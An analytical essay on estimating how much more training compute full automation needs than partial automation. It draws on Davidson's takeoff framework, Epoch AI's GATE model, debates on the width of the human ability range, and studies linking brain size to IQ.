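# Estimating the gap from partial to full automation from the range of human ability and the history of game-playing AI

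## The gap between partial and full automation

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how long it will take to get from AI that can do some of people's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. They call this period the takeoff. A short takeoff would leave governments, companies and safety researchers little time between the first large economic effects and machines that could replace all human thinking at work. Because the takeoff has not happened, forecasters cannot measure its length from past data, so they estimate it from component quantities. One of these is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the computing power needed to train AI that can do all of this work to the computing power needed to train AI that can do some of it.

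Tom Davidson introduced the concept of this gap in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. His report extended Bio Anchors, a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Bio Anchors estimated the computation for only one level of capability, and Davidson needed two levels to estimate the time between them. His best guess was that training AI capable of full automation would take 10,000 times as much computation as training AI capable of partial automation, and the median time between the two in his simulations was about three years.

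Davidson estimated the 10,000 figure, which nobody had measured, by combining evidence on how language models improve with scale, how brain size relates to intelligence, and how much training a Go program needed to go from amateur to champion strength. How well the evidence from brains and games supports this estimate depends on what exactly the number stands for.

### The two ends of the gap

The upper end is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many systems together. The full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. In a plumber's work, seeing and hearing the problem and choosing a plan are cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not.

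"Readily" adds two conditions. Using AI for the task must be profitable once an organisation has paid for the engineering and workflow changes, and the organisation must be able to make those changes within a year if it treats them as a priority. An AI that could do a job only after a decade of rebuilding offices around it would fail the second condition.

The lower end is AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and a percentage of tasks needs a rule for counting them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

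weight of a task = pay people earned while doing that task ÷ all pay people earned

An accountant who earns $40 an hour and spends 500 hours a year reconciling ledgers adds $20,000 to the total pay for that task. The weights are fixed at their 2020 values because a task's share of total pay tends to fall once machines do it cheaply. If the weights were updated, AI could take over more and more work while its percentage hardly changed.

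Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary, but he has reasons not to use 5% or 50%. A few isolated successes, such as driverless vehicles, could push AI past 5% without being much evidence of its general ability. By 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy, and the measurement would start too late. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so 20% of labour's share is roughly $10 trillion a year. He put the AI of 2023 below 1%.

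To define takeoff time, Davidson switches from "perform" to "automate". AI can automate a task when it can perform it and there are enough chips to run copies in place of everyone who does the task now. The extra condition rarely made a difference in his simulations. Both words refer to what AI could do. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes 20%-AI as AI that could readily automate a fifth of the work, whether or not it is actually used that way.

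### Effective compute

Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). This count leaves out half of the progress, because better algorithms let later models get more out of the same arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the FLOP count by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software.

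That requires a base year, and he uses 2020. A quantity in 2020-FLOP is the number of operations developers would have needed to get the same result with 2020 algorithms. The numbers are very large, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Four OOMs, for example, are a factor of 10,000.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more 2020-FLOP it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. In Davidson's central scenario, AGI takes 10^36 2020-FLOP and the 20% system takes 10^32, so the gap is four orders of magnitude.

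Measuring the gap in effective compute relies on a strong assumption. Davidson supposes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years to experiment, and that every later advance in algorithms only reduces the amount needed. The measure therefore cannot represent an invention that makes possible what no amount of computation could have achieved with 2020 methods. Epoch AI, a research institute, also uses effective compute in its own economic model. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, cannot show that an improvement may help large training runs more than small ones, and omits the supply and quality of data.

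### Why nobody can read the gap off the record

Measuring the gap directly would require knowing the training costs of an AGI and of a system that just reaches 20%. No one has yet trained an AGI. The 20% system would be hard to recognise even if we had it, because no one keeps a list of all cognitive tasks and the pay attached to each, new tasks keep appearing, and the test of "readily" depends on what organisations could do in a year if they tried.

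The gap cannot be longer than the distance from the largest existing training run to the one needed for AGI. When Davidson was writing, the largest run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, that distance was 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). (The *Takeoff speeds report* rounds this to 12. The published summary gives 7.5, which does not follow from its own two numbers.) Davidson then used his judgement to lower the upper limit. He thought that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27 FLOP, would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks, which leaves less than nine OOMs. He considered anything from about one OOM to about eight plausible.

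The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with rising water representing what machines can do. Arithmetic and chess lie on low ground, while science and art are up in the hills. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents the 2020 economic value of the tasks on it. The effective FLOP gap is the extra effective compute needed for the water to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

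The size of the gap depends on how hard the remaining tasks are for machines once 20% of tasks have been automated. Difficulty for machines need not match difficulty for people. Chess takes people years to learn, but machines mastered it early. If most of the remaining tasks are only slightly harder for machines than the first 20%, a small further improvement in AI would automate nearly all of them. The gap would then be narrow, unless a few tasks were much harder than the rest, because full automation requires machines to do every task.

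### From orders of magnitude to years

Once there is a number for the gap, the arithmetic is short:

years = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

The yearly gain has three sources. Developers spend more money on their largest training run, each dollar buys more operations as hardware improves, and each operation achieves more as algorithms improve. Effective compute is the product of the three, so their growth rates add:

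growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an illustrative case in which AGI takes 10^36 2020-FLOP and a weaker system takes 10^30, a gap of six OOMs. If spending grows at 30% a year, hardware at 40% and algorithms at 40%, the rates sum to 110% a year, and crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

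Davidson's growth rates are instantaneous, meaning that growth compounds continuously. A rate of 110% therefore multiplies effective compute by e^1.1, or about 3.0, each year. That is about 0.48 OOMs a year, so six OOMs take about 12.6 years, which rounds to 13. If 110% were an ordinary annual percentage, effective compute would multiply by 2.1 each year, and six OOMs would take almost 19 years. The adding-up rule holds exactly only for instantaneous rates.

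Dividing the size of the gap by the speed of AI progress also requires an average speed over the whole gap. In Davidson's full simulation, the speed changes because partly capable AI takes over some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. The size of the gap therefore affects both how much progress is needed and how much of that progress AI can help speed up.

### What Epoch AI did with the gap

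GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is Epoch AI's simulation of how investment in AI leads to automation, which then funds more investment. It uses a formula based on Davidson's gap to calculate the share of tasks that are automated. Below a threshold of effective compute, the share stays at its starting value, which is 10% by default. Above the threshold, it rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at the amount needed for AGI. The gap is the distance between the threshold and that amount. Epoch AI's online documentation lists the gap among the settings that most affect the results.

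The setting takes the form of a fraction:

gap fraction = OOMs from 20% automation to full automation ÷ OOMs from today's largest training run to full automation

If the parameter is zero, AI automates nothing more until AGI arrives, and if it is one, automation climbs steadily from the present. The default in *GATE* is 0.55, although the heading above its explanation reads 0.52, and the permitted range is 0.4 to 0.8. The requirement for AGI is 10^36.5 and the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25, so 10.8 OOMs lie between them. Multiplying by 0.55 gives a gap of 5.9 OOMs. Davidson's best guess is four OOMs, which is a gap close to 90 times smaller in compute. The permitted range gives gaps of 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs, all larger than his.

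Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in GATE has little to do with human ability, so it is not a check on what brains and games imply. Epoch AI started from studies that found some tasks newly open to automation or predicted much more automation over the coming decade. It assumed that compute would grow by five OOMs in a decade and so placed the threshold near 10^30.5, which left a gap of six OOMs to the requirement of 10^36.5 for full automation. If it had chosen a requirement ten times higher and kept the same threshold, the gap would have grown by one OOM without any new evidence about how tasks differ. Epoch AI describes its evidence as weak. GATE also counts physical tasks, which Davidson leaves out, so the two estimates measure slightly different things.

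### An inference in four steps

The argument from human ability to takeoff time runs as follows.

1. Choose a human range: a span of performance from a stated low level to the best human.
2. Find out how much compute it takes a machine to cross that range in one domain, such as Go.
3. Carry that amount over from the one domain to all cognitive tasks.
4. Convert the result to years with the formula above.

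Choosing a range requires a scale of ability, and the evidence uses two. Games have Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points each player will win, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A player with an Elo rating of 2000 has an expected score of 0.76 per game against one rated 1800. A 400-point lead raises this to 0.91, ten times the opponent's expected score, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Elo points measure the odds on a logarithmic scale, much as orders of magnitude (OOMs) do for compute, so researchers can sensibly ask how many Elo points a doubling of compute adds.

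The usual unit for comparing people on intelligence and most other traits is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people spread around the average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the SD at 15 points. A score of 130 is two SDs above average, and on a bell curve about one person in 44 scores higher. This locates someone within a population, but estimating how much more work that person gets done requires separate evidence.

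On either scale, the length of the human range depends on where it starts. In chess, the range from someone who has just learned the rules to the world champion is far longer than the range from a weak professional to the champion, and "the human range" could mean either one without a stated low end.

Davidson is most doubtful about extending the result from one domain to all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes that comparisons of brain size treat intelligence as a one-dimensional spectrum, as if a system good enough for one task were about equally good at the rest. But machines have always had a comparative advantage at some tasks, in that, relative to people, they are far better at these than at other tasks. Davidson suggests that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture,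 with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. A gap measured by the value of tasks in 1700 would have been very wide, and the range of ability among farmers would not have predicted it.

Any error in the estimated gap produces a proportional error in the estimated number of years. At the illustrative case's pace of 0.48 OOMs a year, each OOM of gap adds 2.1 years, so Davidson's plausible range of one to eight OOMs becomes 2 to 17 years.

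## How wide is the range of human ability?

Forecasters disagree about which human range to use, the first step of the inference, because they disagree about how wide any such range is. If a dull person and a great scientist are almost equal in ability compared with the range of all possible minds, a machine that matches the dull person should soon overtake the scientist, and the gap between partial and full automation should be small. If the two are far apart, machines could take decades to get from one level to the other.

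### The case for a narrow range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the best-known case for a narrow range in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He argued that people tend to picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with human minds. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the remaining space for minds that nobody has built. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

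Yudkowsky argues from biology that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. All people belong to one species, and their brains have the same major parts in the same arrangement. Whatever genetic differences separated Einstein from a dull person were minor adjustments to that shared design. A common version of the argument adds that people's brains are nearly equal in size, but this premise is weaker. In a sample of 46 men cited by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, the largest brain had over 40% more volume than the smallest.

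For AI, this means that developers who have built a system as capable as a dull person have done nearly all the work of building one as capable as Einstein. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that does not stop at Humanville Station.

The premise that all humans share the same brain parts does not by itself show that the village idiot is close to Einstein in ability. One early reader, in a comment collected under *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. By the same reasoning, mice would be close to Einstein too. The argument therefore needs a measure of how much a difference in design matters, and Yudkowsky does not supply one.

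### Grace's reply

Katja Grace answered him in *The range of human intelligence*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. She separates performance, meaning how well a mind does at tasks people care about, from development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that performs at that level. The drawing treats them as one quantity. Two brains could have similar designs but perform very differently, and neither difference has to match the effort an engineer would need to get from one to the other.

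Grace argues that the human range of performance is wide compared with everything below it. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Similarly, people's legs have nearly the same design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

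She also notes that programs took decades to climb from beginner to champion in chess and Go, which would be odd if the two levels were practically the same. Grace (2015) adds in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that general AI need not move through the human range faster than narrow AI. A system that combines many narrow skills, each passing through the human range at a different time, would still improve gradually overall.

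This evidence is uneven. The people in Shockley's laboratories and the Putnam contest had already been selected for talent, and Grace concedes that learning, motivation and other traits besides intelligence may account for part of the spread. Most of her machine examples are board games. Still, the evidence is enough to refute the claim that people of similar anatomy must perform at similar levels.

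### Harmful mutations

Grace's explanation for the mismatch between similar brains and dissimilar performance comes from genetics. Every child carries some new mutations that neither parent had, and a few of them do harm. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, because their carriers leave fewer descendants on average, but new ones keep arriving. The number in circulation settles where arrivals equal removals:

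harmful mutations per person = new harmful mutations per generation ÷ share that selection removes per generation

Suppose, for illustration, that each person is born with one new harmful mutation and that 1% of harmful mutations are removed each generation. The average person would then carry about 100. Some people carry more than others, and some mutations do more damage. If any of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence regardless of how hard it would be to design a better brain.

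An engineer learns very little about how to improve a working machine from one that fails because a part is broken. Grace's extreme example is a brain-dead patient, whose brain may have almost the same architecture as a healthy person's. That similarity doesn't mean that getting an AI from the patient's level to the healthy person's is a small job.

Her argument weakens the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar, but it equally weakens the opposite inference. If human ability would vary in any case, then wide variation is no evidence that developers will need a long time to cross the range. Grace accepts this and concludes that researchers can infer little about the pace of AI from human variation until they know more about what causes it. For example, a finding that people became much smarter when their brains used more energy would suggest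 that scaling up a machine yields large gains in ability.

### Scott Alexander's candidate explanations

Alexander had believed Yudkowsky's argument until he read Grace's evidence, and then looked for a way to reconcile the two. Mutations explain why people differ, but he still could not see why the difference between two people should be comparable to the difference between a person and a mouse.

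One of his alternatives is that the brain's power is mostly unavailable for tasks like chess. The brain evolved for seeing, moving and dealing with other people, so a novice has to work out chess moves slowly and indirectly, while an expert has learned to use the fast machinery directly. Yudkowsky himself observes in his essay that a brain with trillions of synapses needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, which fits this explanation. Driving fits it less well, because judging distances and steering around obstacles are close to what brains evolved to do, but self-driving cars still spent years between the level of the worst human drivers and that of the best.

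Machines may also seem to linger in the human range only because their strengths and weaknesses average out. A self-driving car can have far quicker reflexes than any person and still handle an icy road far worse. Alexander thought this was partly right, but he was surprised that the average landed within the human range so often. Selection may explain some of that. People arrange contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, and a task stays interesting for longer when human performance on it varies widely.

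The explanation Alexander found most complete is that people are so far above other animals that even a modest fraction of the distance is enormous. In his illustration, a mouse scores 10 on an imaginary scale, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still much smarter than the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. If AI took five years to go from zero to the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same speed, it would need 37 or 38 years to go from the village idiot's score to Einstein's. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, mentions this idea and finds it plausible only in some domains.

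The scale is invented, so it shows only that the two sets of intuitions can be consistent. Evolution made the leap from apes to people quickly by its own standards and without redesigning the brain from scratch. If the leap was as large as the scale implies, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, which would make a slow takeoff less likely.

### Four choices that set the width

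Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different ranges. The width depends on whether they compare innate ability or trained skill, whether they include everyone or only practitioners, where they set the low end, and what unit they use.

Barnett thinks the dispute partly confuses the ability to learn with competence already acquired. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would crush him even blindfolded, but Carlsen has practised for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played. The fair comparison is between people who have practised equally, and Barnett expects a much smaller spread among them. A reader commenting on Grace's 2015 post made a similar point using an analogy with language models. Developers first train a model on general text and may then train it further on one subject. A large improvement from the extra training would be little evidence of how good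 the general training was. Similarly, the gap between a novice and a champion may mostly reflect differences in practice.

Barnett goes further and claims that people's learning abilities differ little. Measurements of students cast doubt on this. In *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, Skycak describes a recent study in which students at the 75th percentile learned twice as fast as students at the 25th. He argues that the study understates the difference because it attributes all differences in initial performance to earlier knowledge, when some students learn more from the first lesson. *Critique of Paper* adds that the 75th percentile is far below the level of mathematics students at elite universities. If learning rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of two between those percentiles implies a factor of almost eight between people two standard deviations above and below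 the average. That extrapolation depends on the assumed curve, but even a factor of two between fairly ordinary students does not seem small.

The range depends on the population measured, because most people never attempt most skilled tasks. The median person does not play chess, so a range that includes everyone starts with people who don't know the rules. Restricting the range to practitioners removes them, but practitioners differ greatly in how much they have practiced, and the result then depends on who chooses to take part. The Putnam entrants were all unusually good at mathematics, but their scores still ranged from zero to 100 because the problems were too hard for most of them.

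AI Impacts observes that human performance on almost any task extends down to zero, since a comatose person can do nothing. It also suggests that people's abilities are spread between incapacity and mastery, so the worst performers are not isolated cases. A range that starts from the worst performer is therefore wide by definition and has little bearing on when AI becomes useful. Starting from an average person, or from the weakest person an employer would pay to do the task, gives a narrower and more economically meaningful range.

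The choice of unit can change how wide the range of human ability appears, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that someone moving chess pieces nearly at random has an Elo rating of 0, a casual player has 1000 and the world's best player has 2850. The lower gap is 1000 points and the upper gap is 1850, not quite twice as large. But if we measure each gap by the ratio of the two players' expected scores against each other, the lower gap is a factor of about 300 and the upper gap is a factor of about 42,000, more than 130 times as large.

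Elo points are more suitable than ratios of expected scores for forecasts in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, because differences in Elo and differences in OOMs both add up. Ratios multiply, so placing them on a line, as both Yudkowsky and his critics often do, is misleading. IQ only ranks people within a population, so someone who scores 130 does not have 30% more of anything than someone who scores 100.

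### How much output varies at work

Records of workers' output avoid some of these problems because they cover trained people and use units with a true zero. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) measured the SD of employees' output as a percentage of average output. Unlike earlier studies, they corrected for random measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for selective hiring, which makes workers look more alike than the full pool of applicants.

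The spread was larger in jobs that required people to process more information. Sales jobs had a considerably larger spread than any of the three groups below. The last two columns convert the published percentages into ratios, assuming that output is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The ratios compare a worker two SDs above average on that logarithmic scale with a worker two SDs below.

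| Complexity of job (excluding sales) | SD as share of average output, from Hunter and colleagues | Strong worker's output ÷ weak worker's output | The same ratio in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 32% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| High | 48% | 6.2 | 0.8 |

About 95% of the people in a job fall between those two workers, and even in the most complex group of jobs, the stronger worker produces less than ten times as much as the weaker one. A normal distribution would give nearly the same ratio for simple jobs, but for complex jobs it would imply that the weaker worker produces almost nothing.

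O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, reached a much more dramatic result. They tested whether a bell curve or a power law better fitted each of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Under a power law, extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, and a few people can account for much of the total. They left out supervisors' ratings because companies often tell supervisors to grade on a curve.

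Their largest study counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted better than a bell curve in every field. In agriculture, a bell curve predicted about 35 authors with ten or more articles, but there were 460. The same pattern appeared among 17,750 entertainers. For example, 64 of the 3,313 people nominated for Grammy music awards had more than ten nominations, where a bell curve predicted five. Among politicians, the power law fitted better in only 31 of 42 samples.

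The bell curve was bound to fit badly in these comparisons. The study of researchers included only people with at least one article in a top journal. In agriculture the average was 1.91 articles and the SD 2.54, so a bell curve with those values would give more than a fifth of the researchers fewer than zero articles, and it could not have fitted however much the top researchers published. The counts also mix people who spent the whole period in research with people who published once and left, which would stretch the distribution even if they were all equally skilled.

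O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with the bell curve, so its better fit does not establish that performance follows a power law. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that log-normal distributions usually fit such data better, and that the data is often insufficient to tell which distribution is right. It recommends asking what share of the total comes from the top 10% or 1%. The fuller review it is based on, Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, gives little weight to the psychological papers on heavy-tailed job performance because of doubts about their statistical methods.

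Daniel and Todd found that the top 1% of people produce a much larger share of total output in some fields than in others. Where output is heavy-tailed, as with scientific citations, start-up valuations, income and media sales, their share ranges from 4% to over 80%. For simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier, Daniel and Todd give 3% to 3.7%, based on Hunter and colleagues. Those figures look about twice too high. If output follows a bell curve with standard deviations of 19% and 32% of the mean, the top 1% of workers produce about 1.5% and 1.9% of the total. This correction makes output in simpler jobs look even more equal and widens the contrast with heavy-tailed fields.

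### Narrow in biology, wide in output

Small differences between people can turn into large differences in results. In the 1930s, the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used intelligence tests, collected measurements of basic capacities for his book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to a contemporary review, the book draws on some ninety major studies, with samples of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people, and covers traits from height and pulse rate to card sorting and memory span. Wechsler left out the most extreme cases and compared people near the top with people near the bottom. The higher measurement was often only two or three times the lower.

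Modest differences in basic skills can multiply into large differences in output on complex work. Suppose that a scientific result requires someone to choose a good problem, design a test, carry it out, interpret the data and write it up, and that output is proportional to the product of these five skills. A researcher twice as good as a colleague at each skill would then produce 32 times as much.

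Markets can widen these differences further. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. A reader of Daniel and Todd's review objected that such an author is probably only a little more talented and has a slightly better marketing team, but the winner takes most of the sales. Daniel and Todd agreed that differences in outcomes need not reflect differences in talent. Citations work similarly, since researchers tend to cite the best-known paper on a subject even when the next one is almost as good.

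Yudkowsky could therefore be right about brains even if Shockley's tenfold differences are real. Output matters more directly for automation. Davidson's definition of AGI requires AI to do each task as well as a human professional, and an employer deciding whether to use AI will compare it with the trained person who would otherwise do the job. Neither comparison depends on how similar that person's brain is to a novice's. The relevant range runs from the weakest worker worth employing to a competent professional, and for most tasks the top of that range is well below Einstein's level.

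Differences in output can still overstate gaps in capability, because a company can run many copies of an AI. If one copy sorts documents at a third of a good clerk's speed, three copies match the clerk. Extra copies help much less when the task demands a quality that no single copy can reach. A thousand mediocre physicists, for example, may never produce general relativity. Extra copies could probably make up for most of the spread that Hunter and colleagues measured in simple jobs, but for a smaller share of the spread in research.

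In fields where the winner takes most of the rewards, AI can cross the human range quickly even when people's results vary widely. If the bestselling author is only slightly more skilled than the median one, a small improvement in AI could take it from negligible sales to most of the market. The number of OOMs between two people's results is therefore a poor guide to the number of OOMs of compute between the AI systems that could match them.

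## From brain size to training compute

To convert the range of human ability into an amount of compute, forecasters need a case in which ability and computing power both vary and researchers have measured both. Human brains are one such case, because they compute, they differ in size, and researchers have compared their size with intelligence test scores in thousands of people. If slightly larger brains tend to go with slightly higher scores, a forecaster can estimate how much larger a brain would need to be to cover the whole human range, and how much compute it would take to train an AI model that is larger by the same factor.

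Davidson does this in the *Takeoff speeds report* and credits most of the reasoning to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The derivation has five steps.

1. A person whose brain is 10% larger scores about 4.5 IQ points higher on average.
2. Brain volume is proportional to the number of operations the brain performs per second, so 10% more operations per second also go with 4.5 points.
3. An AI model gains as much from a 10% increase in its operations per second as a brain does.
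4. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so a model ten times larger gains about 110 points.
5. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so the larger model takes 100 times as much compute to train.

A gain of 110 points would take a system from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson's intuition is that a system at 45 could perform less than 20% of cognitive tasks and one at 155 could perform nearly all of them. The effective FLOP gap would then be two OOMs. In his published summary, Davidson rounds the figures to 5 and 120 points and describes the fourth step as "extrapolating heroically".

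The fifth step comes from the Chinchilla scaling rule, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Under this rule, a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. Each piece of data then takes twice as many operations to process, and there is twice as much data, so training compute quadruples.

Davidson also considers two changes that shrink the gap. The first is to assume that training compute grows in proportion to model size instead of its square, as it would if AI training scaled like human learning. A person with a larger brain doesn't live through more experience, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much computation to learn over a lifetime. The second is to use a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, which halves the number of points.

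| How training compute grows | IQ 45 to 155 | IQ 70 to 125 |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of model size | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| In proportion to model size | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |

The narrower range is closer to the span from the weakest worker worth employing to a competent professional. But the top of the range should probably be somewhat higher than an IQ of 125, because about one person in 21 exceeds that score and AGI has to match professionals in every occupation, including theoretical physics.

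### Where the 4.5 points come from

The figure of 4.5 points depends on how strongly brain volume and IQ correlate and how much brain volume varies. If two traits have a correlation of r, people who are one SD above average on the first are, on average, r SDs above average on the second. An SD of IQ is 15 points, so:

IQ points per 10% of brain volume = correlation × 15 × (10% ÷ SD of brain volume as a share of its mean)

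A correlation of 0.30 and an SD of 10% reproduce Davidson's 4.5 exactly. Grace used almost the same inputs in 2015, with a correlation of about a third, and concluded that doubling brain size would add roughly two SDs of intelligence.

The correlation has fallen as studies have grown. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) traces the decline from the first brain-scan study, which reported 0.51 in 40 college students in 1991. Later analyses that pooled many studies found 0.37 in 858 people, then 0.29 in 1,530. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled results from 8,036 people and found 0.24. The correlation was 0.30 in the published results but only 0.17 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish strong results. The published figure of 0.30 is also the correlation that reproduces Davidson's 4.5.

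Nave and colleagues avoided this bias by registering their analysis plan in advance. They used scans of 13,608 adults over 40 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and adjusted for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. The correlation was 0.19, and brain volume accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation was the same when they adjusted for local deprivation and place of birth instead of ancestry.

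But the test was crude, with 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and random error in a test weakens any correlation with it. After correcting for that error, Nave and colleagues estimated a correlation of up to 0.25. The corrected figure suits Davidson's purpose better, because he wants points on a proper IQ test. Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, pooled published studies of healthy people and found that the correlation rose with test quality, from 0.21 with fair tests to 0.39 with excellent ones. But when Nave and colleagues combined several tests into broader measures of intelligence, the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.21, so test quality may not explain the whole difference.

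More recent papers give different values. Lee and Morris (2025), a review of genetic research on intelligence, puts the correlation at about 0.25, citing a 2022 analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, a genetic study of 47,316 people, uses about 0.40, higher than any of the pooled estimates above.

The table shows the results of Davidson's main calculation with several of these correlations. Every row keeps the SD of brain volume at 10%, the range at 110 points and the square rule for training compute. The last row uses a comparison between siblings, discussed below.

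| Source of the correlation | People | Correlation | IQ points per 10% | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value that reproduces Davidson's 4.5 | – | 0.30 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), all results | 8,036 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), unpublished results | 2,822 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Nave and colleagues, as measured | 13,608 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
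| Nave and colleagues, corrected for test error | 13,608 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), within families | 1,022 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

If the correlation is 0.19, making a brain ten times larger adds about 69 points instead of 109, and the gap grows from 2 OOMs to 3.2. AGI would then need about 1,600 times as much training compute as the weaker system, instead of 100 times.

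The SD of brain volume matters as much as the correlation, and 10% may be slightly too high. *The evolution of human intelligence* (2006) used 19 brain-imaging studies to estimate that genetic differences alone produce an SD of about 7.8% of the mean. Nave and colleagues cite research in which genes account for about 80% of the variance in brain anatomy. If so, the full SD is 7.8% divided by the square root of 0.8, or about 8.7%. With a smaller SD, a 10% difference in volume is more unusual and goes with a larger difference in IQ. An SD of 8.7% reduces the gap at a correlation of 0.19 from 3.2 OOMs to 2.8.

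### Does a larger brain cause a higher score?

The calculation needs the causal effect of size on ability, because it estimates what happens when developers make a model larger. Brain size and ability could be correlated even if size had no effect on ability. For example, children in richer families might have better nutrition, which makes their brains grow larger, and better schools, which raise their test scores.

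Comparing siblings removes the differences between families. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the sibling with the larger brain also tends to score higher. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had not found this. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people, after correcting for test error, and 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698 people, where they measured head circumference instead. Head circumference correlates imperfectly with brain volume (0.72 to 0.86, according to *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background*), so the correlation with volume in the second sample was probably somewhat higher.

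Something that differs between siblings, such as an illness, could still affect both brain size and test scores. Genetic evidence helps with this problem because, if brain size affects intelligence, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also tend to raise intelligence. Variants that raise intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in other ways. In a test described by Lee and Morris, all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume had effects on IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ had effects on brain volume in the same direction. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used genetic differences as a natural experiment and also found that genes for a larger head in infancy go with higher intelligence scores.

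Lee and Morris conclude that the association is probably causal, but add that the pattern weakens when researchers include variants from larger studies of brain size. They suggest that volume may stand in for the real cause, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

There is therefore good evidence that the effect of brain size is above zero, but its size is less certain. The sibling correlation of 0.18 gives a gap of 3.4 OOMs, compared with 2.4 for the corrected correlation of 0.25 among unrelated people. Converting the sibling correlation to a gap assumes that siblings' differences in IQ and in brain volume are smaller than those in the general population by the same proportion. If the reduction is greater for brain volume than for IQ, the same correlation implies more IQ points per 10% of volume and a smaller gap.

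### Is volume a good measure of computation?

Brain volume includes tissue and fluid that contribute unequally to computation. In UK Biobank, grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons and most of their connections, was more strongly associated with test scores than white matter or fluid. Another reason for caution is that men's brains were considerably larger on average, but men and women differed little on the cognitive tests. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features, such as women's thicker cortex, may compensate for the difference in volume.

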